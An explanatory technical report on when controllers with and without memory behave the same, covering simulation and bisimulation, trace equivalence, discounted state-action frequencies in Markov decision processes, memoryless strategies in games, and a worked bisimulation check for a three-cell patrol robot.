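# Behavioural equivalence of controllers with and without memory, and how far simulation relations reach learned policies

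## Controllers, memory and observable behaviour

A controller is a rule that turns observations into actions. For example, a thermostat reads the temperature and switches a heater on or off, and a program steers a warehouse robot based on its sensor readings. A controller produced by machine learning is usually called a policy. The system the controller acts on is called the plant, a control engineering term that covers a heated room, a robot or a simulated game.

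Some controllers choose each action from the current observation alone, while others also use a memory of earlier observations. This difference may or may not be visible from the outside. Two controllers are behaviourally equivalent if no outside observer could tell which of them is at work. The question of equivalence comes up whenever an engineer wants to replace one controller with another, for instance a trained neural network with a small machine that a person can inspect. The standard method comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines mathematically. It pairs up the states of the two systems and checks that paired states can match each other's steps. Such pairings are called simulations and bisimulations.

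The plant produces an observation from its current state, the controller responds with an action, and the action moves the plant to a new state. This cycle then repeats. The plant and controller running together are called the closed loop. Its trace is the sequence o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, … of observations and actions that an outside observer can record. The plant's inner state and the controller's memory influence the trace but do not appear in it.

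### Three kinds of controller

Write O for the set of possible observations and A for the set of possible actions.

A memoryless controller is a function k: O → A, so it always gives the same action for the same observation. In *Private memory confers no advantage*, Alexander cites the policies in Stable Baselines3, a reinforcement learning package, as examples.

A history-dependent controller is a function h: O⁺ → A, where O⁺ is the set of all non-empty finite sequences of observations. If the controller is deterministic, its input doesn't need to include past actions, because h and the past observations determine them. If the controller chooses actions at random, the observations no longer determine them, so the history must include past actions as well.

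A finite-state controller sits between these two. It has a finite set M of memory states, a starting state m₀ and two functions:

- δ: M × O → M, which updates the memory;
- λ: M × O → A, which gives the action.

When the controller receives observation o in memory state m, it performs action λ(m, o) and moves to memory state δ(m, o). In automata theory, this is called a Mealy machine. In a Moore machine, the action depends only on the memory state. *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents*, which treats Mealy machines as simple agents, shows how to convert each kind of machine into the other. A Mealy machine becomes a Moore machine by splitting each memory state into copies, one for each action it can produce, so that the state alone determines the action. A Moore machine becomes a Mealy machine by moving the action from each state onto the transitions that enter it. A memoryless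 controller is a Mealy machine with a single memory state.

Some history-dependent controllers cannot be implemented with finite memory. *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* groups observation histories into classes, with two histories in the same class if the controller takes the same further actions after both, whatever observations follow. A deterministic controller that gives one action per observation, and never revises an earlier one, has a finite-state version exactly when the number of classes is finite. A controller that outputs 1 on every fifth step and 0 otherwise needs five classes, since its output depends only on the position within the cycle. A controller that outputs 1 whenever the number of 1s seen so far is a perfect square needs infinitely many classes, so no Mealy machine can reproduce it.

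Alexander proves that for every agent with private memory, which the environment cannot read, there is an agent without it that reads only past observations and actions, and that the two give every finite history the same probability in every environment. The theorem excludes environments that can simulate the agent itself. If the first agent is deterministic, the second can recompute its memory by replaying it on the history, so the memory state is only a summary of what the first agent has observed. If the notes the first agent writes to memory are partly random, the second agent chooses each action with the probability that the first would choose it, given the history so far. Private memory can still save computation, because even with finitely many possible notes, Alexander's construction may have to run the original agent on a number of cases that grows exponentially with the length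 of the history.

### A robot that patrols three cells

A robot moves along a corridor of three cells, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Action L moves it one cell to the left, and action R moves it one cell to the right. Taking L in cell 0 or R in cell 2 would leave it in place, but neither controller below does either on its patrol. The plant state is a pair (cell, heading), where the heading is the last action. The robot starts at (0, L), as if it had just moved left into cell 0.

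Controller H observes only the cell. It keeps one bit of memory, m, which starts as L. In cell 0 it sets m to R, in cell 2 it sets m to L, and in cell 1 it leaves m unchanged. It then performs the action m. As a Mealy machine, H has M = {L, R}, with δ(m, 0) = R, δ(m, 2) = L, δ(m, 1) = m, and λ(m, o) = δ(m, o). Because the action always equals the new memory state, H is almost a Moore machine.

Controller K has no memory but observes both the cell and the heading. It performs R in cell 0 and L in cell 2, and in cell 1 it repeats the heading.

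| Step | Plant state | H's bit, before → after | H's action | K's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, L) | L → R | R | R |
| 1 | (1, R) | R → R | R | R |
| 2 | (2, R) | R → L | L | L |
| 3 | (1, L) | L → L | L | L |
| 4 | (0, L) | L → R | R | R |

Under either controller the robot visits cells 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 and so on, and an observer who writes down cells and actions records 0, R, 1, R, 2, L, 1, L, 0. Both controllers use the direction of travel to choose the action at cell 1. H stores the direction in its bit, while K reads it from the plant. A memoryless controller that observed only the cell would give the same action on every visit to cell 1, so the robot would end up moving back and forth between two cells.

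The table shows only that the two closed loops agree over one lap. To prove that they agree at every step and in every state they can reach, we need to write both in a common mathematical form.

### Transition systems and traces

Larsen, Schilling and Srba, in *Simulation Relations and Applications in Formal Methods*, define a labelled transition system by its states, the labels its steps can carry, and its transitions, each of which leads from one state to another under one of the labels. It can be drawn as a graph with labelled arrows. *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) describes it as an automaton without fixed initial and final states. The set of states may be infinite. The notation s –a→ t means a transition from s to t with label a. A trace of s is the sequence of labels along a path that starts at s, and two states are trace equivalent if they have the same set of traces.

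A closed loop becomes a transition system once one decides what goes into the states and what goes onto the labels. For the robot, let the label be the current cell together with the action. The loop with K has states (cell, heading), and its first transition is

(0, L) –0,R→ (1, R).

The loop with H needs the bit as well, so its states are triples (cell, heading, m), with the bit as it stands before the update. Its first transition is

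(0, L, L) –0,R→ (1, R, R).

The labels agree although the states have different structures. An observer sees only the labels, and everything else is internal bookkeeping. In some definitions, the public information is on the states instead of the transitions, and paired states must carry equal labels. To compare two separate systems, we treat them as one system with two disconnected parts.

### Simulation and bisimulation

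A relation R between states is a simulation if, for every pair (s, s′) in R and every transition s –a→ t, there is a transition s′ –a→ t′ with (t, t′) in R. Then s′ simulates s, meaning that s′ can match every step of s and can continue to do so from the states they reach. R is a bisimulation if the reverse also holds, so that for every pair (s, s′) in R and every transition s′ –a→ t′, there is a transition s –a→ t with (t, t′) in R. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation contains the pair.

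According to decomposition.al's *where simulation came from* (2025), Robin Milner introduced simulation in two memos, from 1970 and 1971, and a 1971 conference paper. He wanted to relate a real program with awkward data structures to the tidier program its author had in mind. The two-way version, bisimulation, appeared a decade later in Park's *Concurrency and Automata on Infinite Sequences*, where "simulates" has the opposite direction from today's usage. Logicians and set theorists found bisimulation at roughly the same time, according to Sangiorgi's *Origins of bisimulation and coinduction* (2011).

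Larsen and colleagues describe simulation and bisimilarity using a game with two players and two tokens, one on each of the states being compared. In each round, the antagonist moves their token along a transition, and the protagonist must move the other token along a transition with the same label. A player who cannot move loses, and the protagonist wins if the game never ends. The state s′ simulates s exactly when the protagonist can always win with the antagonist's token starting on s and the protagonist's on s′. The game for bisimilarity is the same, except that the antagonist may swap the tokens before each round.

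An example in Sangiorgi's *An Introduction to Bisimulation and Coinduction* (2012) shows how to find a bisimulation. The first system alternates between two states, P₁ –a→ P₂ and P₂ –b→ P₁. The second has three states, with Q₁ –a→ Q₂, Q₂ –b→ Q₃ and Q₃ –a→ Q₂. A natural first guess pairs P₁ with Q₁ and P₂ with Q₂. This works for step a, but step b takes P₂ to P₁ and Q₂ to Q₃, and the guess does not contain the pair (P₁, Q₃). Adding that pair makes the relation a bisimulation, because a leads from (P₁, Q₃) to (P₂, Q₂), which is already there. The systems are therefore bisimilar, even though they have different numbers of states and so no one-to-one renaming of states turns one into the other.

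### Why simulation in both directions is not enough

Two states can simulate each other without being bisimilar. Larsen and colleagues give a small example. State s₁ has a single a-step, to a state where both a and b are possible. State s₄ has two a-steps, one to a state where both a and b are possible and one to a state where only b is possible. All further steps lead to dead ends.

States s₁ and s₄ simulate each other. State s₄ can match s₁ by always moving to the successor with more options, and s₁ can match s₄ because its single successor can do whatever either successor of s₄ can do. In the bisimulation game, however, the antagonist moves from s₄ to the successor that allows only b, and the protagonist must answer by moving from s₁ to its single successor. The antagonist then swaps the tokens and plays a, which the protagonist cannot match.

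Each simulation holds on its own because the two use different pairings. The one that matches s₄ against s₁ pairs the poorer successor with the richer one, which works in only one direction. A bisimulation requires a single pairing that works in both directions.

Dead ends, states with no outgoing transitions, are the main concern with controllers. Every state simulates a dead end because there are no transitions to match. *Preliminaries*, a thesis chapter on behavioural equivalences, adds a step into a dead end to a process. The original and extended processes simulate each other but are not bisimilar. A closed loop that sometimes halts permanently could therefore pass a simulation check in both directions against one that never halts.

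Equality of traces is weaker still. Sangiorgi compares two vending machines. One takes a coin and then lets the customer press tea or coffee. The other fixes which of the two buttons will work as soon as the coin goes in. Both have the same traces, but a customer who wants tea can get stuck at the second machine. *A short introduction to process theory* (2016) describes bisimulation as preserving the stages at which choices occur as well as the traces. Bisimilar states always simulate each other, and states that simulate each other always have equal traces, but neither converse holds in general.

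### Deterministic systems

All these counterexamples need a state with two different transitions under the same label. A transition system with no such state is deterministic. In a deterministic system, trace equivalence and bisimilarity coincide, so mutual simulation, which lies between them, coincides with both. *Mining Diamonds in labeled Transition Systems* (2025) treats this as known. Park had already proved the corresponding result for finite automata, that two deterministic automata accept the same sequences exactly when a bisimulation links them.

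*Trace semantics via determinization for probabilistic transition systems* (2018) gives a version of the proof for systems with outputs on their states; the version here is for labelled transitions. Suppose s and t have the same traces. Because the systems are deterministic, each trace w leads from s to exactly one state s_w and from t to exactly one state t_w. Let R contain all the pairs (s_w, t_w). The empty trace puts (s, t) into R. If s_w has a step with label a, then w followed by a is a trace of s, and hence also of t. Since w leads from t only to t_w, t_w must have an a-step too, and the two steps lead to the pair (s_wa, t_wa), which is also in R. The same argument works with s and t exchanged, so R is a bisimulation.

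The argument depends on determinism at the step where the path "can only have ended in t_w". In a nondeterministic system, w could lead to several states, only some of which allow a, so the argument fails. Park notes that the method does not always apply to nondeterministic automata, which may first have to be translated into deterministic ones.

Both robot loops are deterministic. The plant has one outcome for each action and each controller has one action for each situation, so exactly one transition leaves every state. For H and K, having the same traces is therefore equivalent to being bisimilar. If the robot sometimes slipped, the same label could lead from one state to two different cells, and equal traces would no longer guarantee a bisimulation.

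Even where the two claims coincide, the relation is more practical to work with. The patrol never ends, so nobody can write out complete traces to compare them. The proof technique is to write down the set of paired states and check the matching condition on each pair separately. In the passage of his history of the subject that decomposition.al quotes, Sangiorgi calls this technique perhaps Milner's most important contribution in those early papers. With finitely many states and transitions, it replaces a claim about endless behaviour with a finite list of single-step checks.

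## Deciding what "the same behaviour" means

Controllers H and K agree when they drive the same robot from the same starting state and the observer records cells and actions. They might not agree with a different plant, starting state or kind of record. An engineer therefore has to decide which differences matter before proving that two controllers behave the same. The table lists the main definitions of "the same behaviour", with the most demanding at the top.

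| Sense of "same" | What has to agree | When it is the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop equivalence | The action after every conceivable observation history | The plant is unknown or may change |
| Closed-loop bisimilarity | Every step of the two closed loops and the options left after it, with probabilities where steps are random | Somebody may interrupt or redirect a run |
| Equal traces | The recorded sequences, with their probabilities | Only the finished record matters |
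| Equal discounted frequencies | How often each state and action occur together, with later steps counting for less | A reward matters, but nobody has fixed it yet |
| Equal value | The expected total of one reward | That reward is the whole purpose |
| Same specification | Whether a stated requirement holds | Any controller that meets the requirement will do |

For deterministic controllers in a plant whose state is visible, each sense implies the next, down to equal value. If a specification concerns traces, two controllers with equal traces either both satisfy it or both violate it. If they have only equal frequencies or equal value, one may satisfy it while the other violates it.

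### Histories, steps and traces

Open-loop equivalence also covers histories that the plant cannot produce. Suppose H and K both observe the pair (cell, heading), H ignores the heading, and the history is (0, L), (1, L). H's bit is R after cell 0, so H moves right from cell 1, while K repeats the heading and moves left. This history cannot occur on the patrol, because both controllers move right from cell 0 and the robot arrives in cell 1 with heading R. So H and K are closed-loop equivalent on the patrol but not open-loop equivalent. A faulty heading sensor could still produce this history, and the controllers would then steer the robot in different directions.

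Open-loop equivalence is the same as closed-loop equivalence in every possible plant. If two deterministic controllers give different actions after some history o₁, …, oₙ, then their traces will differ in a plant that emits those observations regardless of the actions. Alexander's theorem on private memory has this strength because it covers every environment that cannot simulate the agent.

For deterministic controllers, open-loop equivalence also gives bisimilar closed loops in any given plant. The bisimulation pairs two loop states whenever they contain the same plant state and the same history led to both. The controllers then choose the same action, so the plant can take the same steps in both loops.

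Deterministic closed loops are bisimilar exactly when they have equal traces, but random ones can have equal trace probabilities without being bisimilar. Suppose the robot starts in cell 0 and should turn back on its first visit to cell 1 in half of all runs. One controller tosses a coin at the start and remembers the result, while another tosses the coin in cell 1. Afterwards both carry on in the same way. Every trace has the same probability under both controllers. As with the two vending machines, the loops are still not bisimilar, because the early toss settles the choice before the robot reaches cell 1. The two controllers also have the same action probabilities after every history, so for random controllers open-loop equivalence guarantees equal trace probabilities but not bisimilarity.

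The timing of the coin toss matters when a requirement concerns the chances that remain partway through a run. *Tableaux for Policy Synthesis for MDPs with PCTL\* Constraints* (Baumgartner, Thiébaux and Trevizan, 2018) uses a logic that can express such requirements by nesting one probability inside another. Its example requires that, with probability at least 0.8, whenever the temperature exceeds 30° there is a chance of at least 0.5 that it will eventually stay below 24°. A similar requirement for the robot is that it always has at least an even chance of moving on to cell 2 when it first arrives in cell 1. The late-toss controller satisfies this, but the early-toss controller violates it in half of its runs.

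If only trace probabilities matter, an early coin toss can often replace a late one, and vice versa. Strauch and Veinott (1966) showed in *A property of sequential control processes* that for any random choice between rules at the outset, some single rule gives the whole process the same probabilities. Kuhn's theorem is a general result of this kind in game theory. Randour (2025) explains in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* that, for players who forget nothing, the theorem makes strategies that randomise once at the beginning equivalent to strategies that randomise at every decision.

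However, the equivalence relies on unlimited memory. Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, show that it fails for finite-state controllers, because the behaviours they can produce depend on which of the starting memory state, the actions and the memory updates are random. In the robot example, a controller that tosses a fresh coin on every visit to cell 1 can produce infinitely many traces, while a finite-state controller that randomises only its starting memory state can produce at most one trace per memory state from a given cell.

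### Frequencies, value and specifications

The weaker senses compare averages over runs. The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a plant model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each state-action pair. A discount factor g, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward at step t by gᵗ, so later rewards count less.

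The discounted frequency of a pair (s, a) adds up the probabilities that it occurs at each step, with the same weights:

ν(s, a) = Σₜ gᵗ · P(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a).

The lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem*, from RL Theory, show that the expected discounted reward is the sum of r(s, a) · ν(s, a) over all state-action pairs, where ν(s, a) is the discounted frequency of the pair. Two controllers with equal frequencies therefore have the same expected discounted reward for every reward function of state and action. Conversely, controllers that match on every such reward function have equal frequencies, because if the reward is 1 for one pair and 0 for all others, the expected discounted reward is that pair's frequency.

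Having the same value under one reward is a much weaker condition. Suppose the robot earns one point for each step it spends in cell 1. Starting from cell 0, H is in cell 1 at every odd step, and so is a memoryless controller that moves back and forth between cells 0 and 1. Both have the value g/(1 − g²), which is about 4.74 at g = 0.9, although the second controller never reaches cell 2.

It also fails a natural specification for a patrol, that the robot should visit both end cells repeatedly. Conversely, a controller that paused for a step in cell 0 on every lap would meet this specification but spend less time in cell 1 and earn less. A controller's value therefore doesn't determine whether it meets the specification, or vice versa. In the synthesis problem that Baumgartner and colleagues study, the plant, the memory and a formula are given, and the task is to find action probabilities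 that satisfy the formula. Any solution is acceptable, however different its traces are from those of other solutions. They fix the memory in advance because the problem is undecidable for controllers with unlimited memory.

### Why a visible state makes memory unnecessary for reward

If the controller sees the full state of an MDP, remembering earlier states does not extend the range of state-action frequencies it can achieve. Derman and Strauch (1966) proved the basic result for finitely many states and actions in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*. For any fixed starting state and any controller, including one that randomises and uses the whole history, there is a Markov policy with the same state-action marginals. A Markov policy chooses its action from the current state and the time alone, and having the same marginals means that at every time t,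 each pair of state and action has the same probability under both controllers.

The Markov policy copies the average choice of the original. At time t in state s, it performs action a with probability

dₜ(a | s) = P(Aₜ = a | Sₜ = s),

where P refers to runs of the original controller. The proof is by induction. At time 0, both controllers are in the same state and choose with the same probabilities. Now suppose that the pair (Sₜ, Aₜ) has the same distribution under both. The next state depends only on this pair, so its probabilities

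P(Sₜ₊₁ = s′) = Σ P(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a) · P(s′ | s, a)

agree too, where the sum runs over all pairs (s, a). The choice of dₜ₊₁ then makes the next action agree as well.

Derman and Strauch call such a rule memoryless even though it depends on the time. In this report, it counts as memoryless only if the observation includes the time.

Mansour (1999) gives the theorem in textbook form in *Markovian Policy*, and *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) credits it to Puterman's textbook on MDPs. Mansour notes in *The Return Function* that the two controllers therefore have the same expected reward over any finite number of steps, the same long-run average and the same discounted total. He adds that the theorem fails if the Markov policy must be deterministic, because the policy needs randomness to stand in for the different histories that can lead to one state.

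If only the discounted frequencies have to agree, the policy can do without the clock too. A stationary policy chooses its action from the current state alone, with the same probabilities at every time. RL Theory defines the one needed here by

π(a | s) = ν(s, a) / n(s),

where ν contains the frequencies of the original controller and n(s) is the sum of ν(s, a) over all actions. In states that the original never visits, any action will do. To see why this works, let μ(s′) be the probability of starting in s′. Under any controller, the state frequencies satisfy

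n(s′) = μ(s′) + g · Σ ν(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a).

For the original, ν(s, a) equals n(s) · π(a | s) by the definition of π. The stationary policy's own frequencies satisfy the same relation because it chooses actions with probabilities π. Both sets of state frequencies therefore solve the same linear equations, which have only one solution because g is less than 1.

*Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) traces the proof to a 1988 paper by Borkar on countable state spaces and notes that it also applies to far more general state spaces. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) studies the question in reinforcement learning, where policies often depend on more than the current state, for instance because training updates them while they run.

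Without discounting, a stationary policy cannot always match the long-run averages of a controller with memory. Suppose a robot can wait in its dock or leave it for good. A controller that tosses one coin at the start, and then either stays forever or leaves, spends half of its long-run time in the dock, averaged over runs. A stationary policy cannot achieve this, because the robot eventually leaves if it has any positive probability of leaving at each step, and otherwise stays forever. A Markov policy can, by leaving with probability one half at time 0 and with probability zero at every later step.

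Derman and Strauch point to earlier examples of this gap and note that it closes if, under every deterministic stationary policy, the process can settle in only one group of states. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) uses a condition of this type, called unichain, under which long-run frequencies do not depend on the starting state.

### A patrol with the right frequencies and the wrong route

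For the patrol robot, the cell alone is a full state, because the heading does not affect where an action leads. The earlier model included the heading only so that K could read it. With the cell as the state, H is a history-dependent controller in a fully observed MDP, so the theorem applies. From cell 0, H repeats the same four steps forever, so each frequency is a geometric series.

| Cell and action | Steps at which H does this | Discounted frequency | At g = 0.9 |
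|---|---|---|---|
| 0, R | 0, 4, 8, … | 1/(1 − g⁴) | 2.908 |
| 1, R | 1, 5, 9, … | g/(1 − g⁴) | 2.617 |
| 2, L | 2, 6, 10, … | g²/(1 − g⁴) | 2.355 |
| 1, L | 3, 7, 11, … | g³/(1 − g⁴) | 2.120 |

The stationary policy with these frequencies, which we call F, moves right in cell 0 and left in cell 2. In cell 1 it moves right with probability

g/(g + g³) = 1/(1 + g²),

which is 0.5525 at g = 0.9. A direct check confirms that the frequencies agree. F is in cell 1 at every odd step, just like H, so its discounted frequency for the cell is g/(1 − g²) = 4.737. It reaches cell 2 one step after each right move from cell 1, which gives 0.9 × 0.5525 × 4.737 = 2.355, as in the table.

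The traces are very different. After visiting cells 0 and 1, F returns to cell 0 with probability 0.4475, which H never does. F completes H's four-step lap with probability 0.5525 × 0.4475, or about 0.247, and has less than a one in a million chance of following H's route for ten laps. If we ignore probabilities, F simulates H because it can move either way in cell 1 and so can match every step, but H does not simulate F because it cannot match the early return to cell 0.

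F also matches H for only one discount factor and one starting cell. At g = 0.5 the required probability of moving right in cell 1 is 0.8, and it falls towards one half as g approaches 1. If the robot starts in cell 1 with H's bit at L, H moves left there first, and the required probability at g = 0.9 becomes 0.4475 instead of 0.5525, so no stationary policy can match H from both starting cells. RL Theory stresses the same dependence on the start for MDPs in general.

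The Markov policy of Derman and Strauch does better here, reproducing H's trace exactly. In cell 1, it moves right at steps 1, 5, 9 and so on, and left at steps 3, 7, 11 and so on. This works because the loop is deterministic, so at each time one pair of cell and action has probability 1, and the marginals fix the whole trace.

Once the loop contains a random choice, even equal marginals at every time do not guarantee the same distribution over trajectories. If the robot starts in cell 1 and a fair coin sets H's initial bit, H visits the two end cells alternately, beginning with either one. At every even step the robot is in cell 1 and moves right in half of all runs, so the Markov policy tosses a fair coin on every visit to cell 1. All its marginals match H's, but after cells 1, 2, 1 it returns to cell 2 half the time, whereas H always goes on to cell 0.

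The literature does not always make this distinction clear. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, which extends the theorem to plants where actions take effect late, says the Markov policy gives "the same process distribution", but the equation that follows equates only the probabilities of single state-action pairs.

Under full observability, then, a controller can match expected reward without memory, but it may still need memory to reproduce behaviour. Replacing H with F would lose no expected reward at the chosen discount factor and starting cell, as long as the reward depends only on the current cell and action. A penalty for turning round in the middle of the corridor would break this condition, because recognising a turn in cell 1 also requires knowing the previous cell.

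Even the claim about reward assumes that the policy uses the whole state. In *On learning history-based policies for controlling Markov decision processes*, Patil, Mahajan and Precup (2024) examine policies that see only features computed from the state, as the later layers of a neural network do. They construct a four-state MDP with a large penalty in one state, and allow only two feature values. If the features depend on the current state alone, no policy can avoid the penalised state. If they are computed from the history, a policy with finite-state memory and a known starting state can perform as well as the best policy that sees the state itself.

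### Winning games without memory

Similar results exist for games, where an opponent takes the place of the random plant. *Games where you can play optimally without any memory* (Gimbert and Zielonka, 2005) studies games in which two players with opposite interests move a pebble along the edges of a finite graph forever. Each edge has a colour, and the players care only about the infinite sequence of colours. The paper shows that both players have optimal memoryless strategies on every finite graph exactly when the preference relation and its reverse are both monotone and selective.

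Monotone means, roughly, that which of two futures is better doesn't depend on the past. Suppose the colours are numbers and the payoff is the highest average reached at any point. After 0000, the future 1111… is better than 2000…, because it brings the average arbitrarily close to 1, while 2000… reaches only 0.4. After 1111, the future 2000… is better, because it raises the average to 1.2. A player who can reach the same position after either 0000 or 1111 needs to remember which one occurred.

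Selective means that a player gains nothing by switching between patterns of play. The requirement to see two colours infinitely often violates this condition, because a player with a separate loop for each colour has to keep alternating. The patrol robot must also alternate if its task is to visit cells 0 and 2 infinitely often, so a deterministic controller like H needs its bit. Randour gives a similar example with a two-state Mealy machine and adds that a memoryless strategy can also win with probability one by randomising. F therefore succeeds at this task too, although it rarely follows H's route for long.

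All these results concern only the outcome. An optimal memoryless strategy guarantees the same worst-case result as the best strategy with memory, but the two may lead to quite different plays. Gimbert and Zielonka also show that if memoryless strategies suffice for each player when playing alone, they also suffice when the two play each other. *Games Where You Can Play Optimally with Arena-Independent Finite Memory* (2020) extends the characterisation to strategies that share a fixed finite memory structure. Without a fixed structure, the one-player result may not carry over to two players. Randour reports that for some objectives, finite memory is enough for each player alone, but the game between them requires infinite memory.

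## Checking two finite controllers step by step

If both controllers and the plant have finitely many states, a finite calculation settles whether the two closed loops are bisimilar. An engineer can carry it out in four steps:

1. Minimise each controller by merging memory states that always lead to the same future actions.
2. Compose each controller with the plant to obtain two closed loops.
3. Propose a relation between the loops. Check that it pairs the starting states, that paired states produce equal labels, and that their successors are again a pair in the relation.
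4. If the check fails, look for a trace that only one of the loops can produce.

### How much memory a behaviour needs

To minimise a controller, we need to measure how much memory its behaviour requires, regardless of the machine that implements it. Let f map each observation history u to the string of actions taken in response. The function f is length-preserving if f(u) contains exactly one action per observation. It is causal if f(u) is always the beginning of f(uw), where uw is u followed by further observations w. A length-preserving rule is not causal if its first action depends on whether the complete history has even or odd length. No controller can follow such a rule in real time, because the first action is due before the history is complete.

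If f has both properties, then f(uw) is f(u) followed by the actions taken during w. We write f_u(w) for these later actions. Two histories u and v (possibly empty) are in the same class, written u ~ v, if f_u(w) = f_v(w) for every continuation w.

Vardhan's *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents*, written during the Dovetail Research Fellowship, proves the theorem mentioned earlier, that a deterministic behaviour has a finite-state controller exactly when it is length-preserving, causal and has finitely many classes. This is a counterpart of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which characterises the sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise.

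The proof in one direction starts from a Mealy machine. The machine emits one action per observation and cannot change earlier actions, so its behaviour is length-preserving and causal. Two histories that leave it in the same memory state lead to the same actions for the same later observations, so they are in the same class. The number of classes is therefore at most the number of memory states.

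For the other direction, suppose there are finitely many classes, and write [u] for the class of u. Build a Mealy machine whose memory states are the classes, starting from the class of the empty history, with

δ([u], o) = [uo] and λ([u], o) = f_u(o).

This definition makes sense only if λ and δ do not depend on which history represents the class. Suppose u ~ v. Then f_u(ow) = f_v(ow) for every w. The first action in this string is f_u(o), so u and v give the same λ. The remaining actions are f_uo(w), so uo ~ vo, and u and v give the same δ. The machine then reproduces f, by induction on the length of the history. If its output so far is f(u) and it is in state [u], the next observation o adds the action f_u(o), which extends the output to f(uo), and moves the machine to [uo].

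The two directions together show that the number of classes is the smallest number of memory states a Mealy machine needs to produce the behaviour. There is a single class exactly when the action depends only on the current observation. If there is a single class, every history u is equivalent to the empty one, so the action after uo is the same as after o alone. Conversely, if only the current observation matters, no history affects any future action. K therefore has one class. H has two, one for each value of its bit, because when it observes cell 1 it moves left for one value and right for the other.

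In one of Vardhan's examples of counting classes, a controller reads a binary number bit by bit, starting with the most significant bit, and outputs the remainder modulo k of the number so far. If the remainder is r and the next bit is b, the new remainder is 2r + b modulo k. With k = 3 and the bits 1, 0, 1, the outputs are 1, 2, 2. Vardhan gives the number of classes as k. This is correct for odd k, because doubling two different remainders modulo k gives different results, so a next bit of 0 produces different outputs.

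For even k, a Mealy machine needs only k/2 states rather than k, because the remainders r and r + k/2 give the same result when doubled modulo k, so no future output separates them. When k = 2, the remainder is the last bit, so a memoryless controller is enough. A Moore machine needs k states for every k, because its state alone must determine which of the k remainders to output.

Another controller outputs 1 until the string 11 has occurred, and 0 from then on. It needs three classes of histories: those that contain 11, those that end in 1 but don't contain 11, and all others. If the next bit is 0, the controller outputs 0 for the first class and 1 for the other two. If the next bit is 1, it outputs 0 for the second class and 1 for the third, so no two classes can be merged.

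The earlier perfect-square controller, which counts 1s, has infinitely many classes. Suppose one history has p ones and a longer one has q ones. We can choose N so large that N² is greater than p and the gap to the next square, 2N + 1, is greater than q − p. After N² − p more ones, the shorter history has N² ones, so the output is 1. The longer one has N² + q − p, which lies strictly between N² and (N + 1)², so the output is 0. For instance, two more ones separate histories of 2 and 5 ones, because 4 is a square and 7 is not. No two histories of this kind share a class, so a controller needs an unbounded counter. *Formal Foundations for Controlled Stochastic Activity Networks* (Movaghar, 2025) ranks policies by their memory and places those with a stack or a tape above those with finite memory.

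### Merging memory states

Partition refinement finds the classes from a given machine. It first removes any memory states that the machine cannot reach, then groups the rest into blocks, with two states in the same block if they give the same action for every observation. If two states in a block lead to different blocks under the same observation, the method splits the block to separate them. It repeats this step until no block needs splitting, and the final blocks are the classes.

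For example, let C be a controller that ignores its observations and repeats the actions R, R, L, L. Number its memory states 0 to 3. Grouping the states by action gives the first partition, with blocks {0, 1} and {2, 3}. State 0 leads to state 1, which is in the same block, but state 1 leads to state 2, which is in the other block, so we must separate 0 and 1. We must separate 2 and 3 for the same reason. C therefore needs all four states.

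Yet from (0, L), C and H produce the same patrol, with the trace 0, R, 1, R, 2, L, 1, L and so on, although C needs four memory states and H needs two. The classes measure what a controller needs to respond to every possible history, including those the plant never produces. A minimal machine is unique apart from the names of its states, so two controllers are open-loop equivalent exactly when their minimal machines differ at most in those names. H and C are not equivalent in this sense, because if the first observation is cell 1, H moves left and C moves right. For the closed-loop question, minimising only reduces the number of states that go into the next step.

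### Running each controller with the plant

*The Similarity Control Problem with Required Events* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models a controlled system as a synchronous product. Each state is a pair of a controller state and a plant state, and the pair can take a step under a label only if both the controller and the plant can. *Controller Synthesis for Bisimulation Equivalence* (Tabuada, 2007) uses the same composition for transition systems.

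A Mealy machine can be treated as a transition system whose states are the memory states. For each observation o, memory state m has one transition, labelled (o, λ(m, o)), to state δ(m, o). In the plant, state x with observation o has a transition labelled (o, a) for each available action a. In the product, the plant determines the observation and the controller determines the action. K observes the heading as well as the cell, so its product labels contain both. Removing the heading leaves the labels that the outside observer records.

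The corridor has six plant states. Its product with H, which has two memory states, has twelve states, and its product with K has six. In each product, the robot reaches four states from its starting state. The product can stop for good if one component offers no label that the other accepts, so the controller needs an action for every observation it may receive, and the plant must accept that action. Wang and colleagues similarly require that a supervisor, which permits or forbids events instead of choosing one, not block events outside its control.

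The product can be infinite even when the controller is finite. In a reply to a reader, Vardhan points out that an environment that records the agent's actions and later returns them as observations works like a writable tape, and the combined system can be arbitrarily powerful. The head of a Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer, is a finite automaton. The corridor robot has a one-bit version of this tape, because the plant stores K's last action as the heading and K observes it at the next step. If the plant could store an unlimited number of actions, the product could have infinitely many states and the check might never finish.

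### The relation between H and K

The natural candidate for a bisimulation relates state (c, d, m) of the loop with H to state (c, d) of the loop with K whenever H's bit m equals the heading d. With three cells and two headings, this gives six pairs.

| Loop with H | Loop with K | Label in both | Successors | On the patrol? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, L, L) | (0, L) | 0, R | (1, R, R) and (1, R) | Yes, start |
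| (1, R, R) | (1, R) | 1, R | (2, R, R) and (2, R) | Yes |
| (2, R, R) | (2, R) | 2, L | (1, L, L) and (1, L) | Yes |
| (1, L, L) | (1, L) | 1, L | (0, L, L) and (0, L) | Yes |
| (0, R, R) | (0, R) | 0, R | (1, R, R) and (1, R) | No |
| (2, L, L) | (2, L) | 2, L | (1, L, L) and (1, L) | No |

The starting states form one of the six pairs, the two loops have the same label in every row, and every successor pair is also among the six. The relation is therefore a bisimulation, so H and K produce the same trace forever. The last two rows are unnecessary because the robot cannot arrive in cell 0 by moving right or in cell 2 by moving left. The other four rows form a bisimulation by themselves.

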